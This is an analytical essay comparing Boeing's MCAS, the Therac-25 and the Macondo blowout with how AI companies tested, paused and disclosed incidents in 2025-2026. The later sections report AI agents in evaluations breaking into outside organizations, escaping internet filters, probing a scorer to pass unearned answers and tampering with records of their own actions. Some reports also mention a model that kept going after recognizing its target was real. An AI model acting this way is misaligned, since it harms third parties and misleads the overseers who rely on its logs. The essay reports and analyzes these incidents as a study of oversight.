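Boeing's hazard rating depended on the assumption that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognize it as a "runaway stabilizer", a fault that 737 pilots already trained for, and react within about four seconds. FAA guidance used the same figure, so Boeing could rely on it in its safety analysis.

In Boeing's 2012 simulator tests, one pilot reacted in about four seconds with help from a crewmate. The other took more than ten seconds and found the result catastrophic. An engineer then asked his colleagues whether they should keep the rating at hazardous or "step up to catastrophic" because some pilots would not recognize the problem quickly enough.

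Boeing kept the lower rating. Two pilots are too few to show how pilots in general would respond, but such different results were a good reason to test more. The four-second figure was also poorly supported, as the Joint Authorities panel found no studies behind the FAA's guidance on reaction times. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced all the alarms that a broken sensor would set off. The pilots in both crashes therefore had more warnings to sort out than the pilots in the simulator, and the combination was confusing.

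Boeing recorded the slow reaction in six versions of an internal MCAS document between 2015 and 2018, the last when the MAX was already carrying passengers. The document rated the failure hazardous on the condition of "pilot training to recognize the runaway and use of teamwork". Boeing could say that pilots already had that training, since every 737 pilot learns to deal with a runaway stabilizer. But it was also working to ensure that pilots would not train in a simulator for the MAX, and it had asked the FAA to remove MCAS from their manual. The clearest link between commercial pressure and the safety analysis is that Boeing's sales promise limited the pilot preparation on which the hazardous rating depended.

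In 2016, Boeing's engineers and test pilots judged repeated MCAS activations no worse than one. The minutes of the meeting that settled the question record the conclusion "therefore no additional flight testing". On the Lion Air flight that later crashed, MCAS activated more than 20 times. Investigators found in a simulator that after two activations without a response from the pilot, the control column became too heavy to move.

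These exchanges look worse in hindsight than they did at the time. An aircraft program generates a huge number of technical questions, and investigators looked for the ones that turned out to matter. The committee itself says it is difficult to know whether Boeing deceived people or showed poor judgment. The 2013 record about buzzwords is harder to explain away because the employees themselves gave cost as the reason.

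### Testing time at AI companies

Barkett and colleagues think that rivalry between the United States and China adds to the commercial pressure on AI companies. How long companies test their models, and what they do when the tests are inconvenient, can help show whether that pressure weakens safety analysis.

Criddle (2025), citing unnamed people, reported in the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI's staff and outside testers were getting days to evaluate new models, instead of the months they once had. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one unnamed tester said that some dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, which may well be true. But automation mainly speeds up tests that somebody has already thought of, and the GPT-4 tester was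 describing capabilities that nobody had found before.

Criddle also reported that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model, known as checkpoints, rather than the one it released. OpenAI said they were basically identical. Boeing's paperwork for MCAS similarly described an earlier version, which differed greatly from the final one. A few more weeks of training might change a model very little, but the company itself decides that the difference doesn't matter.

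Outside evaluators have complained about time too. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested OpenAI's o3 before its release. In *Details about METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini* (2025), METR wrote that it had done the work in a relatively short time with only simple supporting software, and that more effort would probably have drawn better performance from the model. Evaluators who run out of time are more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to report one that doesn't exist.

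Companies have released some AI models before their safety documents, or without them. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, which describes a model's testing and limits, about three weeks later. According to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (Zeff, 2025), Google said it had already tested the model and regarded the launch as experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its equivalent of a model card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

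Both explanations are reasonable as far as they go, just as it was accurate to call MCAS part of speed trim. But in each case the maker chose the label, and the label determined how much evidence it had to provide. Neither AI model caused a disaster, so these cases are evidence only of a similar habit.

The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. OpenAI's August evaluations of GPT-6 Astra took several days, and the UK AI Security Institute's results became public on September 28, 25 days after the rollout began. The Next Web reported that in the institute's tests, Astra carried out an unrequested simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, so customers would not have been using the same system. OpenAI may have seen the results before they were published, but the first customers had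 to decide whether to use Astra without seeing them.

OpenAI handled classification better than Boeing. Boeing had a test result that pointed to the most serious category but kept a lower classification. OpenAI put Astra in its most serious category before release, which removed the easiest way to avoid hard questions about safeguards.

### The pauses of 2026

If commercial pressure always won, AI companies would not stop training or hold back finished models. In 2026 several of them did.

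In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The paused training was meant to prepare its latest models for release, according to Axios (2026) in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. In September it said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, the Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

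Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

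The table compares the date each decision became public with the date of the incident before it. A pause may have started before it was announced.

| Decision | Became public | Incident before it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | August 18 | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed a break-in on July 16; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 | 33 days from disclosure |
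| Anthropic's halted evaluations and paused training environments | August 31 | Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations | 32 days |
| Meta's delayed Muse model | September 15 | No public incident at Meta that Zuckerberg cited | None |
| OpenAI's wider pause | By September 25 | An agent in training got around an internet filter on September 20 | At most 5 days |
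| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28 | Failed internal tests; the September 20 incident was the latest before it | 8 days from that incident |

The two August announcements look like reactions to public incidents. OpenAI's came after the victim had disclosed the break-in, and Anthropic's came a month after its own disclosure. Neither shows that the company would have stopped on its own. But both companies reacted quickly compared with the MAX case, in which the plane kept flying for more than four months after its first crash, and they restricted their work although nobody had died.

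The cause of OpenAI's September pause is disputed. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI's account begins with the agent that got around the filter and used an outside chatbot. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) instead connects the pause to incidents over the summer, which OpenAI had disclosed only hours earlier. If OpenAI is right, it acted on a near miss inside the company, with no injured party demanding action. Publicity probably mattered more if the Associated Press is right, though both could have played a part.

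Meta's delay and Anthropic's decision to hold back its next model are more plausible cases of a company resisting pressure, since neither company cited a particular incident that forced it to act. But the evidence comes largely from the companies themselves. Zuckerberg also had a reason to present Meta as careful, because he mentioned its delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

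Pausing can also hurt safety, because a company can't learn what its models can do without testing them. Anthropic halted some evaluations along with its training, and OpenAI's September pause also covered evaluation. Halting evaluations makes sense when the tests themselves are letting agents out onto the internet.

The bigger difficulty is that outsiders can usually see a pause but not an optimistic assumption. Before the first crash, people outside Boeing would have seen an approved aircraft that was selling well. The simulator result and the discussion of buzzwords came out because Congress obtained Boeing's internal records after people had died. No outsider has comparable records from an AI company, so we mostly know about the times when a company chose to stop or something went wrong in public. We can't count the times when someone raised a concern and others decided in a meeting that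 it needed no further testing.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence against the critics. The model was finished or nearly finished, but OpenAI gave up its planned release date after a bad internal test result. Boeing got a bad simulator result in 2012, more than four years before approval, and went ahead without changing its assumption. The comparison is imperfect because regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own recent incidents were all making a release riskier at the time. A company's decision to shelve a model without those pressures would be more informative.

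## How makers respond to the first accident reports

Once a product is in use, customers report what goes wrong, so its maker no longer has to rely on its own predictions. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) received several such reports about its Therac-25 radiation machine and told the hospitals that the machine could not have caused the injuries. The fullest account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), draws on court testimony, letters and AECL's own description of the software.

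### A machine that relied on software

For tumors near the skin, the Therac-25 aimed a weak electron beam directly at the patient. For deeper tumors, it used a beam about a hundred times stronger and put a metal target in front of it, which converted the electrons into X-rays and absorbed much of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the strong beam came on without the target, the patient received a huge dose of electrons.

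AECL's earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that physically stopped the beam when the equipment was in the wrong position. AECL left most of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. It developed that software from the Therac-6's and reused some routines from the Therac-20. Years of safe treatment made the code seem reliable, but on the older machines the hardware would have caught a dangerous software error, perhaps without anyone noticing.

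In March 1983 AECL carried out a fault tree analysis, which starts with an accident and works backward through the failures that could cause it. The company left out programming errors, reasoning that it had tested the software extensively and that software doesn't wear out. The second point is true, but a programming error is there from the first day and causes the same failure whenever the same conditions come up. The only computer errors AECL counted were those caused by broken hardware or random electrical disturbances, and it put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for that number.

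The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the Therac-25 for sale as equivalent to machines already on the market. The FDA did not delegate any certification to AECL, the manufacturer.

### Six overdoses

The first overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, on June 3, 1985. A woman receiving treatment after breast cancer surgery felt intense heat and told the technician that the machine had burned her. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam but fail to spread it out. Three days later, AECL replied that this was impossible. The patient eventually lost her breast and the use of her arm.

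On July 26, a Therac-25 in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped repeatedly during a treatment and indicated that it had delivered no dose. The operator kept restarting it. Four days later, when the patient's injury was obvious, the hospital took the machine out of service. AECL sent an engineer, who couldn't reproduce the problem. The company suspected a faulty switch that signaled the turntable's position to the computer, and in September it modified the machines. It told hospitals that its analysis showed "an improvement of at least five orders of magnitude" in safety, or a factor of at least 100,000.

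AECL could not have known this. It had never reproduced the fault, so it was measuring the improvement to a part that might not have been to blame. In December 1985, hospital staff in Yakima, Washington, noticed striped burns on a patient's hip after a treatment. They had modified their machine that September and, because of AECL's figure, did not believe it could have malfunctioned. They looked for other causes and even X-rayed the patient's heating pad, but its wires did not match the stripes.

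The hospital wrote to AECL on January 31, 1986. On February 24, AECL replied that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the damage, and gave two pages of technical reasons. It added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage to this or other patients". The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. The patient developed a chronic ulcer and needed skin grafts. Her doctors did not connect the injury to the machine until February 1987, about 14 months after the overdose.

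The next two overdoses happened at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler, which had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 over two years. On March 21, 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, then went back and corrected it. The machine stopped, displaying "Malfunction 54" and a dose reading that was far too low. She was used to the machine stopping for minor reasons, so she pressed the key to continue. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so she could not hear or see the patient. He had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. He had been prescribed 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later.

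Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the hospital's Therac-25 and could not reproduce the error. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, AECL's staff told him they knew of no overexposures by any Therac-25. Leveson and Turner call this odd, since AECL surely knew about at least the Hamilton and Yakima injuries, and by its own account had learned around then of a lawsuit over the Georgia injury. AECL suggested an electrical fault instead. An independent engineering firm found none, and the hospital started using the machine again on April 7.

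Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and another patient felt "fire" on the side of his face. He died on May 1. By then AECL had confirmed that the Therac-25 could deliver a massive overdose, but only because Hager had shown the company how to reproduce one.

The sixth overdose happened in Yakima on January 17, 1987, after AECL had corrected the fault found in Texas. The patient should have received 86 rads but probably received at least 8,000, and he died in April.

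### How the hospitals found the fault

After the second Texas overdose, Hager stopped using the machine and sat down with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. Eventually they made "Malfunction 54" appear. The overdose happened only when somebody corrected a mistake in the prescription within a few seconds, which the operator could do because she had typed the same kind of prescription so often. Hager needed some practice to type fast enough.

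An AECL engineer phoned the next day to say that he could not reproduce the error, and Hager told him to type faster. Within two days of the accident, AECL had measured a dose of 25,000 rads on its own machine.

Once the software registered that the operator had finished typing, it took about eight seconds to set the magnets that steer the beam, and it could miss a correction made during that time. Another part of the program still detected the correction and moved the turntable. This left the beam set for X-rays and the turntable set for electrons, and the software did not check that the two matched.

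A different fault caused the last overdose. Before treatment, the software repeatedly ran a setup routine that used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable's position. It made the check whenever the counter was not zero. Each pass added one to the counter, which could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place.

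Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, found the first of these faults in the older Therac-20 as well. His center used its machine for teaching, and fuses blew whenever a new class of students started. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and Borger worked out that certain corrections triggered the same software error as in Texas. On the Therac-20 the error was only a nuisance, because the hardware kept the beam from turning on. The software's good record had depended partly on the hardware that AECL removed.

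AECL's engineers may have believed what they told the hospitals, because the fault was intermittent, the displays showed low doses and careful tests found nothing wrong. Their failure to tell the hospitals about each other's accidents is much harder to excuse. Finding the fault took a skilled operator and a patient physicist, but AECL could have told Yakima about Hamilton and Georgia in a letter. Instead, it told the staff in Yakima that there had been no other injuries when it knew about one, so they didn't know there was a pattern to investigate.

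Even after Hager's discovery, fixing the machine took more than a year. On April 15, 1986, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the key operators used to go back and make corrections, and to tape over the contacts underneath. The FDA declared the machine defective on May 2 and objected that AECL's letter did not explain the danger. The company revised its plan several times. After the sixth overdose, the American and Canadian regulators advised hospitals to stop routine treatments. They did not settle on a final plan, which added independent hardware protection, until the summer of 1987, two years after the first overdose.

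### The FAA's estimate after the first MAX crash

The response to the first 737 MAX crash was much faster. On November 7, 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an airworthiness directive, a mandatory order to airlines, on how pilots should handle the fault. On December 3, it completed a formal risk assessment. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the FAA estimated that without a fix the flaw would cause 15.4 crashes and kill 2,921 people over the life of the fleet.

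Under the FAA's method, any risk above 0.02 requires at least a directive. The MAX's risk was far above that, but the FAA let the aircraft keep flying. It had already issued a directive, and Boeing was working on new software. The FAA did not ground the MAX until after the Ethiopian Airlines crash on March 10, 2019, 97 days after it completed the assessment, FlightGlobal reports. The House committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, accused the agency of having "rolled the dice on the safety of the traveling public", according to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*.

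The FAA's estimate of 15.4 more crashes covered several decades and a fleet that it expected to grow to 4,800 aircraft. If each aircraft flew for 30 years, that would mean about one crash for every 9,400 years of flying by a single aircraft. Fewer than 400 MAX aircraft were in service, so by this rough calculation the chance of another crash in the following 97 days was only about 1%. An official who trusted the estimate could reasonably have thought there was time to fix the software.

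The estimate was probably much too low. *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (AIN, 2019) reports that the estimate assumed 99 out of 100 crews would respond successfully within 10 seconds. In Boeing's 2012 simulator test, one of the two pilots had taken longer than that, but Boeing had not told the FAA. If half of all crews failed, the risk would be about 50 times higher, and a second crash within months would have been quite likely. Even a test with two pilots was better evidence than an assumption not based on any such test. An independent report that Congress later required criticized the FAA for using subjective judgments in place of data.

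Like AECL, the FAA relied on a precise number that understated the danger. The FAA was more open than AECL about the hazard, warning every airline within days, but it had bad information because Boeing had not disclosed the simulator test.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between July 8 and 13, 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, about 700 of its AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they also got into an account at another service and the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company.

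OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion, contacted the FBI before anyone had traced it to OpenAI, and disclosed it on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that an internal alert on July 19 led the company to trace the attack to its own agents a day later. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on July 21.

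OpenAI had already received warnings. An internal team had seen agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission about a month before a security alert on June 27 flagged suspicious activity involving the same board. The staff on call investigated the alert and decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

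The staff's mistake is understandable. They were testing agents that were supposed to look for ways into computer systems, so unusual activity may have seemed like part of the job. The operator in Texas also had good reason to think that a machine that often stopped harmlessly had done so again. Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI companies investigate odd model behavior systematically instead of fitting it into a category of risk they already accept. That's sensible, but a company that fully investigated every alert might have no time for the important ones, and OpenAI has not said how many alerts its staff handled that month.

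The delay also harmed OpenAI. On July 19, three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure, agents broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

OpenAI's response still differed from AECL's. There is no sign that OpenAI told Hugging Face its agents could not have carried out the attack. It connected the attack to its own tests within days of starting to look and admitted this the next day. AECL received complaints naming its machine, yet took more than ten months after the first overdose to confirm that the machine could have caused it.

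### The breaches Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done something similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations, the earliest in April.

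In the most serious incident, a model obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. One of these was at a security company, and the model used credentials it collected there to get further into the company. In the third, a model broke into an internet-facing application and stopped once it concluded the target was real.

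Anthropic began the review on July 23, halted its cyber evaluations the same day and identified all three incidents by July 24. It notified the organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. By then it had reached two of the organizations, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to contact the third.

Meta also disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during testing. On August 8, Freedman and Hadfield cited the Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic cases to argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. That claim is too strong for OpenAI, because Hugging Face had found the attack and contacted the FBI, so investigators might have traced it without OpenAI's help. The argument fits Anthropic's case much better, because only Anthropic and the partner that ran the tests with it are known to have had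 evidence of the breaches, and neither had noticed them.

The table gives the number of days from each event to three later points. The Anthropic figures are ranges because the company gave only the month of its earliest incident. For the Therac-25, "became public" means the day the FDA declared the machine defective, although the lawsuit over the Georgia overdose had been filed months earlier.

| Event | Maker confirmed its product could be responsible | Maker told those affected | Became public |
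|---|---|---|---|
| First Therac-25 overdose, Georgia, June 3, 1985 | 314 days | 316 days, by letter to hospitals with the machine | 333 days |
| First Texas Therac-25 overdose, March 21, 1986 | 23 days | 25 days, by the same letter | 42 days |
| OpenAI's agents' attack on Hugging Face, from July 8, 2026 | 12 days | 13 days at most | 8 days, from Hugging Face; 13 days, from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's earliest incident, April 2026 | 85 to 114 days | 88 to 117 days | 91 to 120 days |

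Nearly all of Anthropic's delay came before it knew what had happened. It then took three days to notify the organizations and six to tell the public. A rule requiring prompt incident reports would have made little difference, since it can't apply to a breach nobody has found. Regular review of the test records would have helped more. Anthropic had the records of its April tests for about three months before it searched them, and the search took only two days.

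The comparison with the Therac-25 is also limited because people outside an AI company are in a worse position than Hager was, even if they are just as determined. A radiation burn is visible and the patient can describe it, so hospitals knew that something had gone wrong long before they knew why. They also had the machine and could experiment on it. Hugging Face could examine what the attackers had done to its servers, but only OpenAI had the records of what the agents were trying to do. An organization that doesn't notice a breach can't report it at all.

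### What the outside investigators could see

AECL never invited an outside review like the one OpenAI arranged. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another independent AI safety organization, about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and arranged interviews with its staff. The two groups published a 91-page analysis on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report.

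The investigation also corrected many news accounts, which had said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. Freedman and Hadfield repeated this claim. METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce an answer for any task. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could make it accept answers they hadn't earned. They had also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. This explanation is more worrying for anyone who relies on such records to detect misbehavior, but OpenAI still let outsiders publish it.

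But OpenAI asked the two groups to look only at July 7 to 13. That period covers the attack but not the internet access that an internal team saw in the spring, the June alert or the week when OpenAI failed to recognize its own agents. These events show most clearly how the company responds to early signs of trouble, and the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of them. That account is more credible because it is fairly damaging to OpenAI, but it does not include the prompt that the agents received.

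Barkett and colleagues suggest a body modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates independently of both the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. METR and Redwood had unusually good access and published a great deal, but the company they were investigating chose which week they examined. Barkett and colleagues also propose an anonymous, no-fault reporting system like the one pilots use. With such a system, the staff in Yakima might have learned that a Therac-25 had injured a patient in Hamilton five months earlier. An AI reporting system could pass on warnings like the ones at OpenAI before an attack, but only if staff recognized them as warnings.

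OpenAI's August disclosures did not cover all of that summer's incidents, either. In late September, it revealed that its agents had also probed US government sites, according to the Associated Press. Companies may need time to investigate before they can say anything reliable.

Anthropic thinks its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the test machines connected to the internet while the models were told that the machines were not. That explains a lot, since a model that believes it is in an exercise has little reason to treat its targets as real. The explanation is less convincing for the most serious incident, because Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that the system was real in all four test runs involved and continued anyway.

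Anthropic published that detail itself and admitted that its newest model had gone further than it should have before stopping. AECL, by contrast, told the staff in Yakima nothing that might have led them to doubt its machine. Anthropic still has an interest in the less alarming diagnosis, as any company would, because a badly connected test environment is easier to fix than a model that keeps going when it knows the harm is real. It planned to give METR all the transcripts and some access to the models, which would let METR check that diagnosis independently.

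## Regulators that also promote the industry

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the Interior Department agency that regulated BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico, had a more direct interest in its industry than the FAA, which collects nothing when Boeing sells an aircraft. MMS leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of what they earned there and inspected their rigs for safety. Critics describe the result as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees.

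### Leases, royalties and inspections

James Watt, President Reagan's interior secretary, created MMS in 1982 by merging the work of two agencies. By 2010 it had roughly 1,600 employees, according to Carrigan in *Reform in Real Time*, and had to balance developing offshore oil and gas, collecting the revenue and protecting the environment.

In 2008 oil companies bid a record $3.7 billion in one MMS lease sale, including $34 million for the block where BP later drilled the Macondo well. Interior Secretary Dirk Kempthorne said the agency had "won the championship". His department's environmental assessments for the area put the most likely size of a large spill at 4,600 barrels, but the Macondo well released more than four million.

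A month after the blowout, President Obama created the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to find out why it happened. The commission's members wrote in their 2011 report that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation, as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. Bob Graham, a co-chairman, said the conflict had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

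Graham also said the industry had "consistently outmatched" the regulators. The Interior Department's acting inspector general, Mary Kendall, told Congress that the instructions MMS used to train its inspectors dated from 1984 to 1991 (Oil & Gas Journal, *DOI's in-house watchdog studying MMS operating gaps*). Drilling had since moved into much deeper water. A Government Accountability Office official added that MMS had persistent trouble recruiting qualified people.

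The inspector general's office had also reported in 2008 that MMS officials who collected royalties in the form of oil had taken gifts from industry officials, used drugs with them and sometimes had affairs with them. *Island Operating Company, et. al* (Department of the Interior Office of Inspector General, 2010) described gifts from oil and gas companies to staff at the Lake Charles office in Louisiana. One inspector had checked a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company. Kendall wrote that all of this happened before 2007, but a press release, *Salazar* (Department of the Interior, 2010), gives the years as 2000 to 2008.

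These scandals are weak evidence about Macondo. The royalty officials did not inspect rigs, and the New Orleans office, not the one in Lake Charles, handled BP's permits. Kendall was more worried about how easily inspectors moved between government and industry jobs, since an inspector who hopes to work for a company has a reason to go easy on it.

### Safety rules from the industry's lobby

The American Petroleum Institute (API) lobbies for the oil and gas industry and also writes technical standards for it. MMS copied many of those standards into its own regulations. This was ordinary practice, because a 1995 law requires federal agencies to use privately written standards where they can, and drillers have expertise in drilling safely and effectively. But the Commission concluded that API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning what nearly every operator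 could already meet. Since MMS relied on API, its regulations had the same weakness.

After accidents in the 1980s, Britain, Norway and Canada began requiring each operator to identify its own risks and demonstrate that it could manage them. MMS considered moving in that direction in 1991 and asked for comments on requiring safety management programs, which are written procedures for tasks such as analyzing hazards, maintaining equipment and reviewing changes of plan. API published a voluntary version in 1993, and MMS did not make it mandatory. In 2009 MMS proposed to require four parts of such a program, but had not finished the rule when Macondo blew out. The Commission faulted API for resisting these efforts, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

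MMS kept proposing rules that the industry opposed, so it was not simply doing what the industry wanted. But it had little support from higher officials, and in 2003 the White House opposed its attempt to make companies report more of the incidents that can warn of a disaster. An agency with conscientious staff can still regulate weakly if the officials above them prioritize production.

The Commission had good evidence that the regulatory system made a difference. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The comparison is less informative about blowouts, because a fatality rate may be a poor guide to the risk of rare large disasters. The National Academies' *Regulatory Reform* distinguishes hazards to individual workers from failures that can kill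 many people at once.

### Two decisions at the Macondo well

On the day of the blowout, BP was preparing to seal the well and leave it until a production crew arrived. Heavy drilling mud had been holding back the oil and gas, and the crew was about to replace much of it with lighter seawater. They first ran a negative pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside the well to see whether anything pushes in from outside. If the seal at the bottom is good, the pressure stays at zero.

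Pressure in the drill pipe climbed repeatedly, reaching 1,400 pounds per square inch, while a second pipe into the well showed none. The seal had failed, but the men in charge accepted an explanation that the mud was distorting the first reading, and they trusted the second.

No MMS rule required this test or told crews how to run or interpret it, and the industry had no written procedure either. BP ran the test anyway, so a rule that only required one would have changed nothing. A rule that defined a passing result could have helped, because a crew seeing 1,400 psi of unexplained pressure would have had to stop or knowingly break the rule.

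MMS did have a rule that the cement plug near the top of a well should normally be no more than 1,000 feet below the seabed. BP asked to put its plug about 3,300 feet down, saying that a shallower one might interfere with equipment it would install later. MMS could allow an exception only if the alternative was at least as safe. An MMS official approved the request in less than 90 minutes, after talking to BP, and the Commission could not tell what, if anything, he had done to check that condition.

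Setting the plug deeper meant removing more of the heavy mud first. In the meantime, the only barriers left were the cement at the bottom of the well, which the crew had just misjudged, and the blowout preventer, a set of valves on the seabed.

BP's team kept changing its plan, and its supervisors on the rig first saw the final sequence that morning. The Commission found no evidence that anyone had formally assessed the risk of the changes. MMS had proposed four requirements in 2009, and one was to review changes. That requirement might not have been enough, however, since BP already had its own safety management system.

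The government's revenue seems unlikely to have influenced the official who approved the plug, because a day's delay would have cost BP a great deal and the Treasury almost nothing. The Commission used the episode as an example of inadequate training. The conflict of interest probably mattered earlier and less directly, when officials decided how many engineers to hire, how well to train them and whether to require anything the industry disliked.

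### What the Commission called a cause

The Commission traced the immediate causes to identifiable mistakes by three companies: BP, its cementing contractor Halliburton, and Transocean, which owned the rig. It thought the mistakes revealed risk management failures serious enough to cast doubt on safety across the industry. It treated weak government oversight as a deeper, systemic cause, because better rules and better-trained officials might have caught the mistakes. The conflict between revenue and safety is a more distant cause that explains why oversight was weak, and the gifts and parties are background.

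Randall Luthi, who ran MMS from 2007 to 2009, rejected the claim of an industry-wide problem. He said in Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel* that companies had drilled more than 43,000 wells in the Gulf without a similar accident. By then he was president of an offshore industry trade group. Such disasters are rare by that count, but most of those wells were in shallow water, where a blowout is easier to stop. The Commission thought the absence of a major crisis had itself made the industry complacent.

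Another objection is that MMS's priorities came from voters and politicians. Carrigan links the decision to break up the agency, made a month after the spill began, to public and political attitudes. If Congress and several presidents wanted cheap oil and lease revenue, a separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure. The FAA's history supports the objection. Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's mission in 1996, but 20 years later FAA managers were still overruling their own engineers on Boeing's behalf.

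The third step of the critics' argument, that regulators were too close to industry, holds for Macondo, but only as a contributing cause. Combining regulation with promotion of the industry made weak oversight more likely, but a regulator could also be weak for other reasons.

### The US government and AI

The US government has conflicting roles in AI. It promotes the industry, and President Trump has made American dominance in AI a priority. His first AI czar, David Sacks, and senior AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, were both venture capitalists. The government is also a customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It also organizes the industry's efforts to police itself. In September 2026 Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary accord, but his administration has not said how it will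 monitor them, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

The Commission recommended self-policing for the oil industry too, but as a supplement to government enforcement. No federal agency enforces safety rules for AI models, so self-policing by AI developers has no federal enforcement to supplement.

The closest thing to a federal safety inspector is a small testing center in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from its parent body, NIST, describes it as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The center tests models before and after release, often with their safeguards reduced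 or removed, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement. The goals of its agreements with companies include "voluntary product improvements".

In August, CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also joined a national program to accelerate AI innovation (NIST, 2026). That alone proves little, since separate centers for manufacturing and critical infrastructure do the work. CAISI's lack of power is more serious. No company or federal agency has a legal duty to act on its findings, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July.

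At Macondo, MMS had the power to refuse BP's request but lacked the expertise to judge it. CAISSI has roughly the opposite problem. Transformer reports that people in Washington rate its technical staff among the best there, but that it had little influence on the administration's decisions to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and to delay, then approve, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Commerce Department formally made the Mythos and Fable decision after a struggle for influence among the president's advisers and several business leaders.

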